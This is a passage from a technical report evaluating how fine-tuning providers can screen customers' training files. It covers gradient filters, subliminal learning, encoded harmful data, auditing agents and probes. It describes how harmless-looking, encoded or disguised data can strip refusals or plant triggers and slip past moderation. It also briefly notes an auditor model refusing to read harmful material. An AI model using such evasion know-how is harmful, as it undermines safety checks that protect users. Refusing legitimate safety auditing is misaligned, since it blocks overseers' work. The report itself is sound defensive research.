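Gradients are closer than activations to what a provider wants to know, because they measure how training on an example would change the model rather than how the model represents it. Gradient methods compare the change a customer's example would cause with the change known harmful answers would cause. The fastest method can now score almost a million examples in about an hour, and filtering with it lowered the success of one automated attack by 14% to 22% in three small models. But the same scores performed close to chance at detecting insecure code unless the model had already trained on that code.

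### What one training step reveals

Suppose a provider trains a model for a single step on a customer's example z. If g(z) is the push that z gives to the weights, and η is the learning rate, the step changes the weights by η × g(z). For a small step, the effect on any other example z′ is approximately

fall in loss on z′ ≈ η × g(z) · g(z′)

A lower loss means a response is more probable. So if z′ pairs a harmful prompt with an answer that complies, training on z makes that answer more likely when the product is positive and less likely when it is negative.

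In a model with only two weights, for instance, the customer's example might have a gradient of (3, 1) and the harmful answer a gradient of (2, −1). Their dot product is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so at a learning rate of 0.01, one training step on the customer's example lowers the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.05. This can happen even if the two texts have no subject or words in common.

The formula describes one small step from the current weights, but a fine-tuning job takes many steps, and the gradients change as the weights move. Influence functions, a family of methods that need more computation, correct for how quickly the gradients change. They estimate how the fully trained model would differ if one example had counted slightly more or less in training.

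### The two-anchor score

He and colleagues turned the formula into a filter. They took ten harmful prompts, paired each with a harmful answer and with a refusal, and averaged the gradients of each group. The two averages serve as anchors, and the score of a customer's example z is

score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

The method first scaled the gradients to the same norm, because the raw dot products between gradients favoured short responses. It also used only the first ten tokens of each response, which usually show whether the model is complying or refusing.

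The refusal anchor was essential. He et al. trained Llama 2 7B Chat on the 100 highest-scoring examples and, separately, on the 100 lowest-scoring ones. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Dataset | Anchors | Highest 100 | Lowest 100 | Random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmful answers only | 46.6% | 53.1% | 13.0% |
| Alpaca | Harmful answers and refusals | 66.5% | 3.8% | 13.0% |
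| Dolly | Harmful answers only | 4.9% | 47.9% | 8.2% |
| Dolly | Harmful answers and refusals | 53.3% | 17.5% | 8.2% |

With only the harmful anchor, the Dolly examples were ranked backwards, so a provider using that ranking would have discarded some of the safest examples and kept some of the most harmful. Adding the second anchor corrected the order on Alpaca. On Dolly, even the lowest-scoring examples did more damage than randomly chosen ones, and results varied a lot between runs.

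The paper's best-known result is an attack success rate above 70% after training on 100 harmless examples. This result came from its embedding method, although Reddy and colleagues attribute it to gradients. The gradient method came close to that rate and was more consistent across datasets. On a set of school maths problems, the embedding method ranked examples in the wrong order, with its top 100 giving a rate of 18.3% and its bottom 100 giving 47.3%. The gradient method's top 100 gave 53.4% and its bottom 100 gave 19.4%.

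### SEAL and the first filtering tests

*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a ranker instead of comparing examples with fixed anchors. The ranker holds one adjustable weight for each example in the customer's file. A model trains on the weighted file and a set of safe examples together, and the ranker lowers the weight of examples the model still fits poorly, on the theory that they conflict with the safe ones. In its main tests, *SEAL* then kept the highest-weighted 80% of the file.

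Training the ranker took 14 to 20 hours, even with small models, while ordinary fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model on the whole file took 16. The ranker learns a weight for each example, so a provider would have to retrain it for every new file. SEAL clearly helped when about a fifth of the file came from a collection of potentially unsafe conversations. With a harmless file, it did slightly worse than random selection on one of the two safety tests.

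Zhang and colleagues included both methods in the filtering test they ran on LARF and DataShield. These are the attack success rates on DirectHarm4:

| Model | Data | No filtering | Two-anchor gradient score | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 23.75% | 17.75% | 16.25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 61.75% | 52% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 80.5% | 71.5% | 53.75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alpaca | 61.75% | 60.25% | 43.75% |

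Both methods left more damage than LARF and DataShield in all four rows. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gradient method's result to its ten-token limit, because the harmful signal in a harmless-looking response may come after those tokens. With specialist data, filtering could do worse than removing examples at random. When Li and colleagues filtered medical questions for Llama 3.1, the attack success rate was 20.5% with the gradient score and 18% with SEAL, compared with 11% after random removal.

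Gradient methods have worked better on openly harmful examples mixed into harmless files. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) removed the 30 most suspicious examples from a file and retrained the model. In one setting, choosing those examples by gradient improved safety more than choosing them with the classifier WildGuard. The method in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) also found more of the examples that weaken refusals than leading moderation classifiers did.

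### SimpleLoRIF

A full gradient contains one number for every weight the provider trains, so storing a gradient for each example in a large file becomes impractical. Reddy and colleagues' method, SimpleLoRIF, reduces both the computation and the storage required.

SimpleLoRIF runs each example through a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and calculates gradients only for the last four transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up the model. The calculation works backwards from the model's output, so it can stop after those four blocks. SimpleLoRIF then uses a random projection to shrink the gradient of each weight matrix to a 32 × 32 grid of numbers, which roughly preserves the products between gradients. Finally, it approximates the 1,024 numbers in each grid with two lists of 32.

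Stopping after four blocks cut the running time by 91.5% compared with using all of them. Reddy and colleagues tested the scores by using them to predict which maths questions a model would newly answer correctly after training. The AUROC was 0.684 with four blocks and 0.65 with two. Even 0.684 is fairly weak for an ordinary subject with no safety complications.

SafeTulu is a filtered version of the Tulu 3 dataset. It leaves out the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public dataset. Processing all 939,343 Tulu 3 examples took 61 minutes on eight H100 processors. At that rate, a single H100 could process a customer's file of 10,000 similar examples in about five minutes.

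Influence functions are much slower than a simple activation filter. In *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions, not counting a compute-heavy preparation step, and 57 seconds with the filter.

### The SafeTulu results

Reddy and colleagues trained four models on the full dataset and on several filtered versions. They tested the models with an automated attack that adds a suffix to each harmful request and repeatedly adjusts the suffix to make the model more likely to comply. The table gives the attack success rates, averaged over three training runs.

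| Model | Full dataset | Random 20% removed | Judge removes 20% | Two-anchor score removes 20% | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest attack success rate for every model. The reduction of "up to 22%" cited in the paper's summary is relative. For Qwen, the rate fell by 10.7 percentage points, from 47.7% to 37.0%. The relative reductions were 20% for Llama 3.2 and 14% for Olmo. Llama 3.1's rate fell by 40% in relative terms but by only 4.7 points, and random removal alone accounted for 2 of those points.

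Training on SafeTulu helped less against a second attack, which approaches the harmful request gradually over several turns of conversation. This attack succeeded 41.7% to 47.0% of the time against the models trained on the full dataset, and 36.3% to 43.3% of the time against the SafeTulu models. Against Llama 3.1 trained on SafeTulu, the suffix attack succeeded only 7.0% of the time, while the multi-turn attack succeeded 37.7% of the time.

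SimpleLoRIF compares examples only with unsafe answers, so it lacks the refusal anchor that He and colleagues found essential. This may explain why it removed 39.4% and 41.0% of two parts of Tulu 3 that contain safety material. One removed example printed in the paper is a plain refusal of an illegal request. SafeTulu improved safety despite these losses, and adding a refusal anchor might improve it further. The two-anchor method did poorly in the same experiment, but it differed from SimpleLoRIF in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether a refusal anchor helps.

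Tulu 3, a broad dataset for turning a model into a general assistant, is also quite different from a typical customer's file. A customer usually uploads a smaller file on one subject, with few or no refusals, to a model that has already had safety training.

### Insecure code before and after training

Emergent misalignment is a harder test because the training examples and the resulting misbehaviour concern different subjects. Reddy and colleagues used the 6,000 insecure-code examples from Betley and colleagues and 6,000 matching examples of secure code. They collected harmful answers that models trained on the insecure code had given to questions unrelated to code. Then they measured whether the gradients of those answers were closer to the gradients of the insecure code than to those of the secure code.

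| Model that computed the gradients | AUROC after training on insecure code | AUROC before |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.604 | 0.552 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.865 | 0.431 |

The paper emphasises the values measured after training, especially the 0.865. A provider screening a file has only the model before training, so the last column is the relevant one. Qwen's 0.552 is barely better than guessing, and Mistral's 0.431 is worse than guessing. Reversing Mistral's ranking would give 0.569, but the provider would not know in advance to do so.

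Even the values calculated before training depend on harmful answers from models that were already misbehaving. A provider could reuse answers from earlier cases, but they might not match the fault in a new file.

A larger model did not reliably solve the problem. Among versions of Qwen2.5-Coder not trained on the insecure code, the AUROC rose from 0.507 with 0.5 billion weights to 0.590 with 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 with 32 billion.

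Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, also computed influence scores with models that were already misaligned. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Removing the most influential 20% of examples and retraining lowered that share to about 40%. Removing a random 20% barely changed it, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

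The ranking was therefore informative, but removing the top fifth could not reduce misalignment much, because training on a random 5% of the examples produced roughly as much misalignment as training on the whole file. The provider would need to reject a file like this instead of filtering it.

Paulo and colleagues also mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard separated the two with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for influence functions. Yet filtering by influence changed the trained model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard did. A check that is better at recognising bad examples is therefore not necessarily better at finding the most damaging ones.

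Kowal and colleagues compared gradients with activations on four mixed files, again using answers from the trained model as references for the gradients. Gradient methods were more reliable when the training subject had little to do with the misbehaviour, as with faulty maths solutions that made a model express malice. A simple activation filter sometimes missed those examples entirely. On a real collection of assistant conversations, however, the same filter gave the best result. A model trained on the 5% of examples the filter rated safest scored as well on following instructions as one trained on the full dataset, and its harm score was 0.8 instead of 2.3.

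A provider could get the better scores by training a private trial model on the customer's file and computing gradients from that model. This would use computing power and create the model that screening is supposed to prevent, although the provider would not have to release it. The provider could also prompt the trial model directly and, if its responses were harmful, use the gradients only to find which examples to remove.

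### Transfer between models

Computing gradients with a small model saves money only if the scores also apply to the model the customer wants to train. They seem to apply reasonably well for general safety damage. Reddy and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights to choose data that helped Llama and Olmo models, including a Llama model 13 times as large. He and colleagues selected 100 Alpaca examples with Llama 2 7B. Training Llama 3 8B on these examples raised its attack success rate to 43.3%, compared with 25.9% for random examples. For Gemma 7B, the rates were 48.8% and 34.2%.

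Scores for emergent misalignment transfer less predictably between models. With harmful answers from Qwen as references, the misaligned Mistral model separated insecure from secure code with an AUROC of 0.832. With answers from Mistral as references, the misaligned Qwen model's AUROC was only 0.247, so it usually ranked the secure code as more dangerous.

Paulo and colleagues also found that rankings of bad-advice examples differed between models. Rankings from two training runs of the same model were similar, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for advice about careers and education. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually worked, but less well than using OLMo's own. A provider that offers several base models should therefore test a shared set of scores on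 each model before relying on it.

### The cost of discarding a fifth of a file

In the SafeTulu experiment, removing a fifth of the data did little measurable harm to the models' abilities. Llama 3.1 scored 67.5% on school maths problems, compared with 68.5% after training on the full dataset, and its scores for general knowledge, harder maths and medicine rose slightly. But Tulu 3 has so many examples on each subject that the remaining ones could easily make up for those removed. A customer with 500 examples would lose 100, possibly including the only ones that cover a rare but important case.

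The filter also removes some kinds of data much more often than others. In one part of Tulu 3, it was 1.74 times as likely to remove requests to write a Python function as the average example, but only about half as likely to remove modelling problems that used calculus. In another part, it was more likely to remove examples in which code failed and the model had to recover. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct, immediately helpful answers may reinforce a general habit of compliance, but they tested only whether these features correlated with removal, not whether they cause damage.

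Removing less data preserves part of the benefit. Reddy and colleagues varied the share they removed for Llama 3.2 1B and measured the success of the suffix attack:

| Share removed | Judge | SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

Removing 10% by gradient achieved more than half of the improvement while discarding half as much data. Removing 40% left the model slightly easier to attack than no filtering did, probably because the filter had started to discard examples that support safety. The best share to remove will differ between files, and a provider can find it only by training and testing several models, which is hardly practical for each customer.

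### Deliberately disguised data

Published tests of the two-anchor score, SEAL and SimpleLoRIF use ordinary harmless datasets, openly harmful examples or, for SimpleLoRIF, insecure code. None of them include deliberately disguised data. In principle, gradients should be harder to fool than a text classifier because they depend on what the model would learn. But a disguised example stands out only if its gradient resembles those of the reference answers, and nobody has shown that this holds for examples designed to avoid detection. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* warns that attackers might manipulate influence scores to hide unsafe data.

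The closest evidence comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that has no visible connection to the trait. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested gradient methods on a harmless trait, a preference for a particular animal. They computed the scores with a model that had already acquired the preference, so this test too was easier than screening.

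Comparing gradients by cosine similarity, much as the simpler filters do, was among the weakest methods and had no statistically significant effect in more than a third of the settings. Influence functions did better, but when used to score whole examples, their effect was indistinguishable from zero for three of the nine combinations of model and animal. They worked more consistently when the researchers left individual tokens out of the training loss instead of dropping whole examples, which suggests the signal lay in a few tokens scattered across the file. Weckbecker and colleagues could not explain why the methods worked for some combinations and failed for others, so a provider would have to validate them separately for each model and trait.

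## Encoded data and harm visible only across the whole dataset

Some harmful files contain no example that looks harmful by itself. A provider can find them only by examining the whole file or the model trained on it. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent can do both, but its best results depend on questioning the trained model. Another method detects over 99% of encoded harmful requests, but it works only after training.

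### How harmless examples can make a harmful file

When a check scores each example separately, the rest of the file doesn't affect that score, even if the provider counts the flags afterwards. But training adjusts the model's weights in response to all the examples, and the effect of each one depends on what the model has learned from the others.

Weak signals can add up across a dataset. Suppose a coin lands heads 55% of the time. A single toss cannot reveal the bias, because a fair coin also lands heads half the time. But 1,000 tosses of the biased coin give about 550 heads, while a fair coin rarely gives more than 530. Checking training examples one at a time can miss a harmful pattern in the same way, because it never combines the weak signals from different examples.

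Examples can also depend on one another. A model may need to train on the rest of the file before it can decode the harmful meaning of an encoded example, and a check that reads the example alone cannot recover that meaning.

A more accurate classifier would not solve either problem. If every example in a harmful file could just as easily come from an honest customer, any rule that flags those examples will also flag honest customers' files.

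### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, limits what any check that reads content can catch. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A "teacher" model told to love cats writes lists of numbers, and the researchers discard anything that isn't a number. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the lists, and it names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

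Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They also showed that misalignment can pass from teacher to student. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory behind this. If the two models start from the same weights, one small enough training step on anything the teacher has written moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The proof does not depend on what the text is about, so a filter that removes suspicious topics does not block the transfer.

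The effect also occurs in ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), student models trained on a teacher model's paraphrases picked up the teacher's preference even after strict filtering. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the paraphrases were unrelated to it and by 18.1 points when they contradicted it. Even a screener that understood the contradicting paraphrases perfectly would therefore draw the wrong conclusion from their content.

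The effect can be fragile, so it is less clear how much it matters to a fine-tuning service. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on data from a teacher model instructed to love wolves. The share of responses mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, but only to about 13% without any. The effect disappeared when training updated all the weights instead of a small LoRA adapter. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) did transfer a trait while training all the weights, but they gave the teacher that trait by altering its activations rather than by instructing it.

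Egler and colleagues consider subliminal learning a less likely route for an attacker because most of the evidence for it comes from teachers and students built on the same model. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that wrote it. A provider could ask for this information when a customer uploads another model's output, though a hostile customer could lie.

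### Pooling weak evidence from many examples

If a hidden signal is spread over a whole file, a statistical test might find it by adding up evidence. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, did this with a base model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. Amram put one of two short descriptions before each text, such as "the assistant loves owls" or "the assistant loves trains", and measured how probable the base model found the text after each. The total score for k texts is

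Λ = sum over i = 1 to k of [log P(xᵢ | description A) − log P(xᵢ | description B)]

where xᵢ is a text and a high total points to description A. On lists of numbers, the AUROC was 0.62 for a single list and 0.96 for 30 lists together. When Amram simply asked GPT-4.1 which assistant had written the 30 lists, the AUROC was 0.68.

This improvement is about what statistics would predict. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the texts are independent, then

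AUROC(k) = Φ(d × √(k/2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the gap between the two average scores, measured in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.62 for one text implies a d of 0.43, which gives 0.95 for 30 texts.

Pooling helps much less when only part of a file carries the signal, because the other examples add noise. If a fraction p of the examples carries it, p × d replaces d in the formula. With the same d, a file of 1,000 examples would give an almost perfect AUROC if every example carried the signal, 0.83 if 10% did, and 0.54 if 1% did. A provider would need another way to find a few bad examples in a large file.

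Amram also tested a model instructed to secretly want to harm the user but act helpfully. After anything suspicious was filtered out, 30 of its answers were enough to distinguish it from a model without those instructions, with an AUROC of 0.94. GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.48. The test identifies where text came from, but it does not predict the effect of training on that text. It also needs a description of the hidden trait in advance, which a provider usually won't have.

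Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict the effect of training directly. They ran every example through the untrained model and averaged the activations at the last word. Then they added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions:

new activation = ordinary activation + α × average activation over the file

The average should shift the model roughly as training would. The table compares the predictions with the results when the researchers trained Qwen3 14B on data that looked harmless but carried a hidden preference. Each figure is the share of responses that named the preferred item.

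| Preferred item | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

Keyword searches and a GPT-4o judge detected nothing in any of the four files. The new method took about 450 seconds of computing time per file, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 seconds for training. But it greatly underestimated one change and got the direction of another wrong. The researchers also tried a range of values for α and reported the best result, which a provider could not do without already knowing the answer.

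The predictions were less useful for safety. The same model gave unsafe responses to 40.75% of test requests before training, 47.85% after training on secure code, and 45.40% after training on insecure code. The method predicted about 45% for both files, so it would have given a provider no reason to treat them differently. The method is also untested on files that mix biased and ordinary examples.

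*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) casts more doubt on this approach. It found no sign of hidden animal preferences in an untrained model's activations, and the gradients were not useful either when the teacher's preference came from its instructions. The two papers used different tests and may not conflict directly, but a provider cannot yet rely on average activations to reveal an unknown trait.

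### What the auditing agent can do

Egler and colleagues built their auditing agent on a general language model, Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could read single lines of the file, request a summary of the whole file, run Python code, and query the two versions of the model. It could also test the trained model on 330 harmful requests, as written or adapted to something it had found in the data. After about 20 steps, it gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

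The researchers tested the agent on eight adversarial fine-tunes of OpenAI models. Two used encoded data, two used insecure code (one with a hidden trigger), and two taught the model to comply under particular instructions. One used subliminal data from a misaligned model, and one hid 10 adversarial examples among 990 ordinary ones. OpenAI's moderation model had flagged nothing in most of these files. The researchers also tested the agent on five harmless fine-tunes, which used Alpaca, HelpSteer, questions about proteins, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. The agent audited every fine-tune 20 times with each set of tools, giving 160 audits of adversarial fine-tunes and 100 of harmless ones per set.

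| What the agent could use | Detected at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Dataset and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Dataset, questions and whole-file summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Dataset, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
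| All of these except Python | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of these with Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |
| Panel of ten audits, with dataset and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 0.843 |

Only the first row describes screening, because every other set of tools needs a trained model. Reading the dataset was still essential to the later tests. The agent could work out a code from examples in the file, send the trained model a harmful request in that code, and decode the response. Questioning the models without seeing the data caught almost nothing.

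The detection rates at 0% and 1% false alarms depend on very few audits. Even if the 100 audits of the five harmless models were independent, the single false alarm behind the 1% rate would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. With all the tools, avoiding that false alarm lowers detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. Similarly, adding Python appears to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2%, but the AUROC doesn't change. The results at 5% false alarms are steadier, and detection there was 17 percentage points higher with all the tools than with the dataset alone.

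**Summarising the whole file.** An agent that reads 20 random lines, one per step, has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of 10 harmful examples in a file of 1,000. To cover the whole file, Egler and colleagues had a smaller model, Claude 3 Haiku, read it in blocks of 100 examples and copy out anything suspicious. Another instance of Haiku then summarised the results for the agent. Using this summary, the agent caught the file with 10 adversarial examples.

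Giving the agent the summary along with the dataset and questions raised detection from 20.3% to 43.7% at a 1% false positive rate. The file with rare examples can explain at most 12.5 percentage points of that gain, because it accounted for only 20 of the 160 adversarial audits. The agent must also have scored other adversarial jobs higher or harmless ones lower. The researchers did not test the summary with the dataset alone, so the benefit to a provider that has not yet trained a model is unknown.

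Separate audits of the same job often gave different scores, partly because an agent could focus too much on a few examples. In a panel version, ten agents audited the job independently, and an eleventh read their conclusions, investigated further and gave the final score. This raised the detection rate at zero false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%. The agents could query the trained model, so this result is not evidence about screening before training.

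Some false alarms were reasonable, since the model trained on Kashmiri occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests and training on Alpaca can weaken refusals. Other false alarms came from misreading the data, as when the agent treated the protein questions as false medical information. The agent also flagged some datasets correctly but for the wrong reason. Subliminal data had the lowest detection rate, and when the agent did flag it, it had often mistaken ordinary formatting instructions for an attempt to get around the model's safeguards.

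An audit with the dataset and questions took several minutes and cost about $1, so a panel would cost more than $10. The fine-tuning jobs cost $120 on average. Audits cost more relative to training when jobs are small, but a provider could not safely exempt small files to save money. Training on the ten examples that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals cost less than $0.20, and a single audit would have cost at least five times as much.

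The choice of auditor also matters. Given the dataset and questions, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Sonnet 4. The researchers avoided the more capable Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse some of the material. Current models are much stronger than Sonnet 4 and may do better, but a provider would need to check that its auditor does not refuse to read harmful data.

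### Forecasting misbehaviour from the file

Newer work suggests that how a model reads the file can matter more than how capable the model is. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of over 5,000 questions, each about whether training a particular model on a particular file would significantly increase one kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy. The deliberately flawed files contained only examples that had passed a safety monitor.

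Frontier models did poorly when they saw 100 examples and had to give a probability, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. On a test set in which half the answers were yes, accuracy was 48.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.0% for Claude Fable 5.

The researchers' own system reached an AUROC of 0.801 by dividing the task into steps. An agent based on GPT-5 searched the file, read perhaps 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples, and wrote a short report on any corrupting patterns. A model then rated how coherently the data pushed towards each of 16 kinds of misbehaviour. The highest rating served as a measure of how broadly the file might corrupt a model. A simple statistical formula combined the ratings with how often each kind of misbehaviour usually appears after training and how often the model showed it beforehand.

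GPT-5.6 Sol reached an AUROC of 0.785 when given the same four measurements, so most of the improvement came from the measurements rather than the formula that combined them.

This is a dataset-level test that works before training, but Chen and colleagues did not try it on disguised data. Flawed examples made up at least 10% of their mixed files, so the results do not show how well the test finds rare ones. It was right 69.7% of the time on the evenly split test set, which is too inaccurate for rejecting customers' files automatically. The researchers measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. Models trained on a conversation dataset filtered using the test's forecasts usually did better on those questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

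### Checks that need the trained model

The highest detection rates for encoded data come from watching a trained model in use. Youstra and colleagues built CIFR, a benchmark that includes seven kinds of encoded harmful data as well as harmless fine-tunes, and tested several monitors on Llama 3.1 70B. The best was a linear probe, which estimates the probability that a request is harmful from the model's activations:

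p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activations at the last word of the request, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1.

The researchers trained the probe on models that had learned four of the codes and on several harmless fine-tunes. It detected every harmful test request in those four codes and between 96.8% and 99.5% in the three codes it had not seen, for an average of 99.4% across all seven. OpenAI's moderation model caught at most 0.2% of the encoded requests in any code. The probe's accuracy on the harmless fine-tunes was at least 99.6%. The researchers did not test it against attackers who knew about it and tried to evade it.

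The probe uses the activations of a model that has already learned the code from the customer's data, so these results do not show that a provider could have screened the datasets before training. Before fine-tuning, the model may be unable to decode the data, in which case its activations would not represent the hidden meaning and the probe could not detect it.

Another monitor in the study more closely resembles dataset screening because it used an unmodified Claude model. The researchers told it to look for encoded messages and gave it examples. It caught every harmful request in five of the seven codes, but only 80.7% and 45.8% in the other two. The test used requests to a trained model rather than training examples, so the detection rate on customers' files could differ.

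Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, found a way to make a trained model describe what it has learned. They gave known behaviours to hundreds of copies of a model, then trained one small add-on that made each copy report its own behaviour. When they attached the add-on to nine new models trained on encoded harmful data, one of its top five descriptions was correct 57.8% of the time. It identified seven of the nine models at least once, reporting that they would comply with harmful requests but never mentioning the codes. All nine models were harmful, so the test could not measure a false positive rate.

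Egan and colleagues looked for subliminal traits without knowing what they were. They trained copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and compared the changes in weights. The skills differed between datasets, but the hidden trait shifted the weights in nearly the same direction each time. Strengthening that shift exposed the trait by making the model mention the teacher's favourite animal in unrelated conversations. A provider could use this method only if it had several datasets from the same source and was willing to train a model on each.

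## Comparing detection rates with the amount that does harm

Whether a 90% detection rate is good enough depends on how many harmful examples the check misses and how much damage they do. Removing flagged examples protects some models well and others hardly at all. Rejecting whole files catches more, but it turns away honest customers unless false positives are extremely rare. If one job in 1,000 is malicious, even the auditing agent built by Egler and colleagues would flag about 18 harmless jobs for each malicious one. The calculations in this section are this report's own and use round numbers for illustration, except where a study is named.

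### What removal leaves in the file

Suppose a file has n examples and a harmful fraction p, and the provider's check has a detection rate r and a false positive rate f. Dropping every flagged example leaves, on average,

harmful examples = n × p × (1 − r)

harmless examples = n × (1 − p) × (1 − f)

The new harmful fraction is the first number divided by the sum of the two. For a file of 10,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, and a false positive rate of 1%, the results are:

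| Detection rate | Harmful examples left | New harmful fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0.51% |
| 74% | 26 | 0.26% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.10% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.01% |

The false positives hardly change the harmful fraction, but they cost the customer 99 good examples.

At a fixed detection rate, the number of harmful examples missed grows with the number in the file. If a second file had 1,000 harmful examples, a 90% detection rate would leave 100, as many as the first file contained before filtering. To leave no more than five on average, the check would need a detection rate of 95% for the first file and 99.5% for the second.

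### Ten examples alone and ten in a large file

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples and nothing else was enough to undo most of its refusals. If screening missed ten harmful examples in a file of 10,000, they would mostly fall into different batches. Each would share its update with many harmless examples, and hundreds of other updates would contain no harmful data. The ten examples may therefore do less damage than they would alone.

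How much less is unclear, partly because findings conflict on whether the number of harmful examples or their fraction of the dataset matters more. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on files of 50, 100 and 200 examples. They measured how closely the change in each model's weights resembled the change produced by purely harmful data. The harmful fraction explained 92% to 97% of the variation in this measure, while the number of harmful examples explained only 61% to 76%. In the trigger experiments by Souly and colleagues, by contrast, the number mattered most.

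The training schedules probably explain the difference. Bao and colleagues always trained for 100 updates of 16 examples, or 1,600 examples including repeats. With a harmful fraction of 10%, the model trained on a harmful example about 160 times, whatever the size of the file. Souly and colleagues trained their Llama models for one pass, so adding harmless data did not reduce the number of times the model trained on a poisoned example. Both results fit the idea that damage depends on how many times a model trains on harmful examples. If a provider fixes the number of passes, that total is the number of harmful examples in the file multiplied by the number of passes, so the number of harmful examples is a safer guide than the harmful fraction.

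Later training on harmless data can weaken an effect. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the trigger's success rate to nearly zero. A provider can't arrange a customer's file this way without knowing which examples are poisoned. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) found a more limited benefit for safety-degrading data. A small share of such examples in a file of 1,000 had small or unstable effects, but when the file contained 1,000 of them, adding increasing amounts of ordinary data only partly reversed the damage.

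*Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test for openly harmful data. The researchers added 100 harmful examples to each of five ordinary datasets and trained five open models for one pass. The largest dataset had 77,577 examples of turning questions into database queries, so the harmful fraction was 0.13%. After training on it, Gemma 2B answered 51.1% of harmful test requests and Qwen 7B answered 48.7%. In the smallest dataset, the harmful fraction was 15 times as high, but the rates were lower, at 34.6% for Gemma 2B and 43.0% for Qwen 7B.

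These results are strong evidence that a tiny harmful fraction can be dangerous even without a hidden trigger. They do not prove that dilution never helps, because the datasets also differed in subject, and the rates were only 10.4% and 24.0% with about 15,000 dialogue summaries. The two Llama 2 models were much more resistant, and neither answered more than 6.0% of harmful requests after training on any of the five files.

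Egler and colleagues hid only ten adversarial examples in a file with 990 ordinary ones, but fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on that file for ten passes produced a harmful model.

### Safety after imperfect filtering

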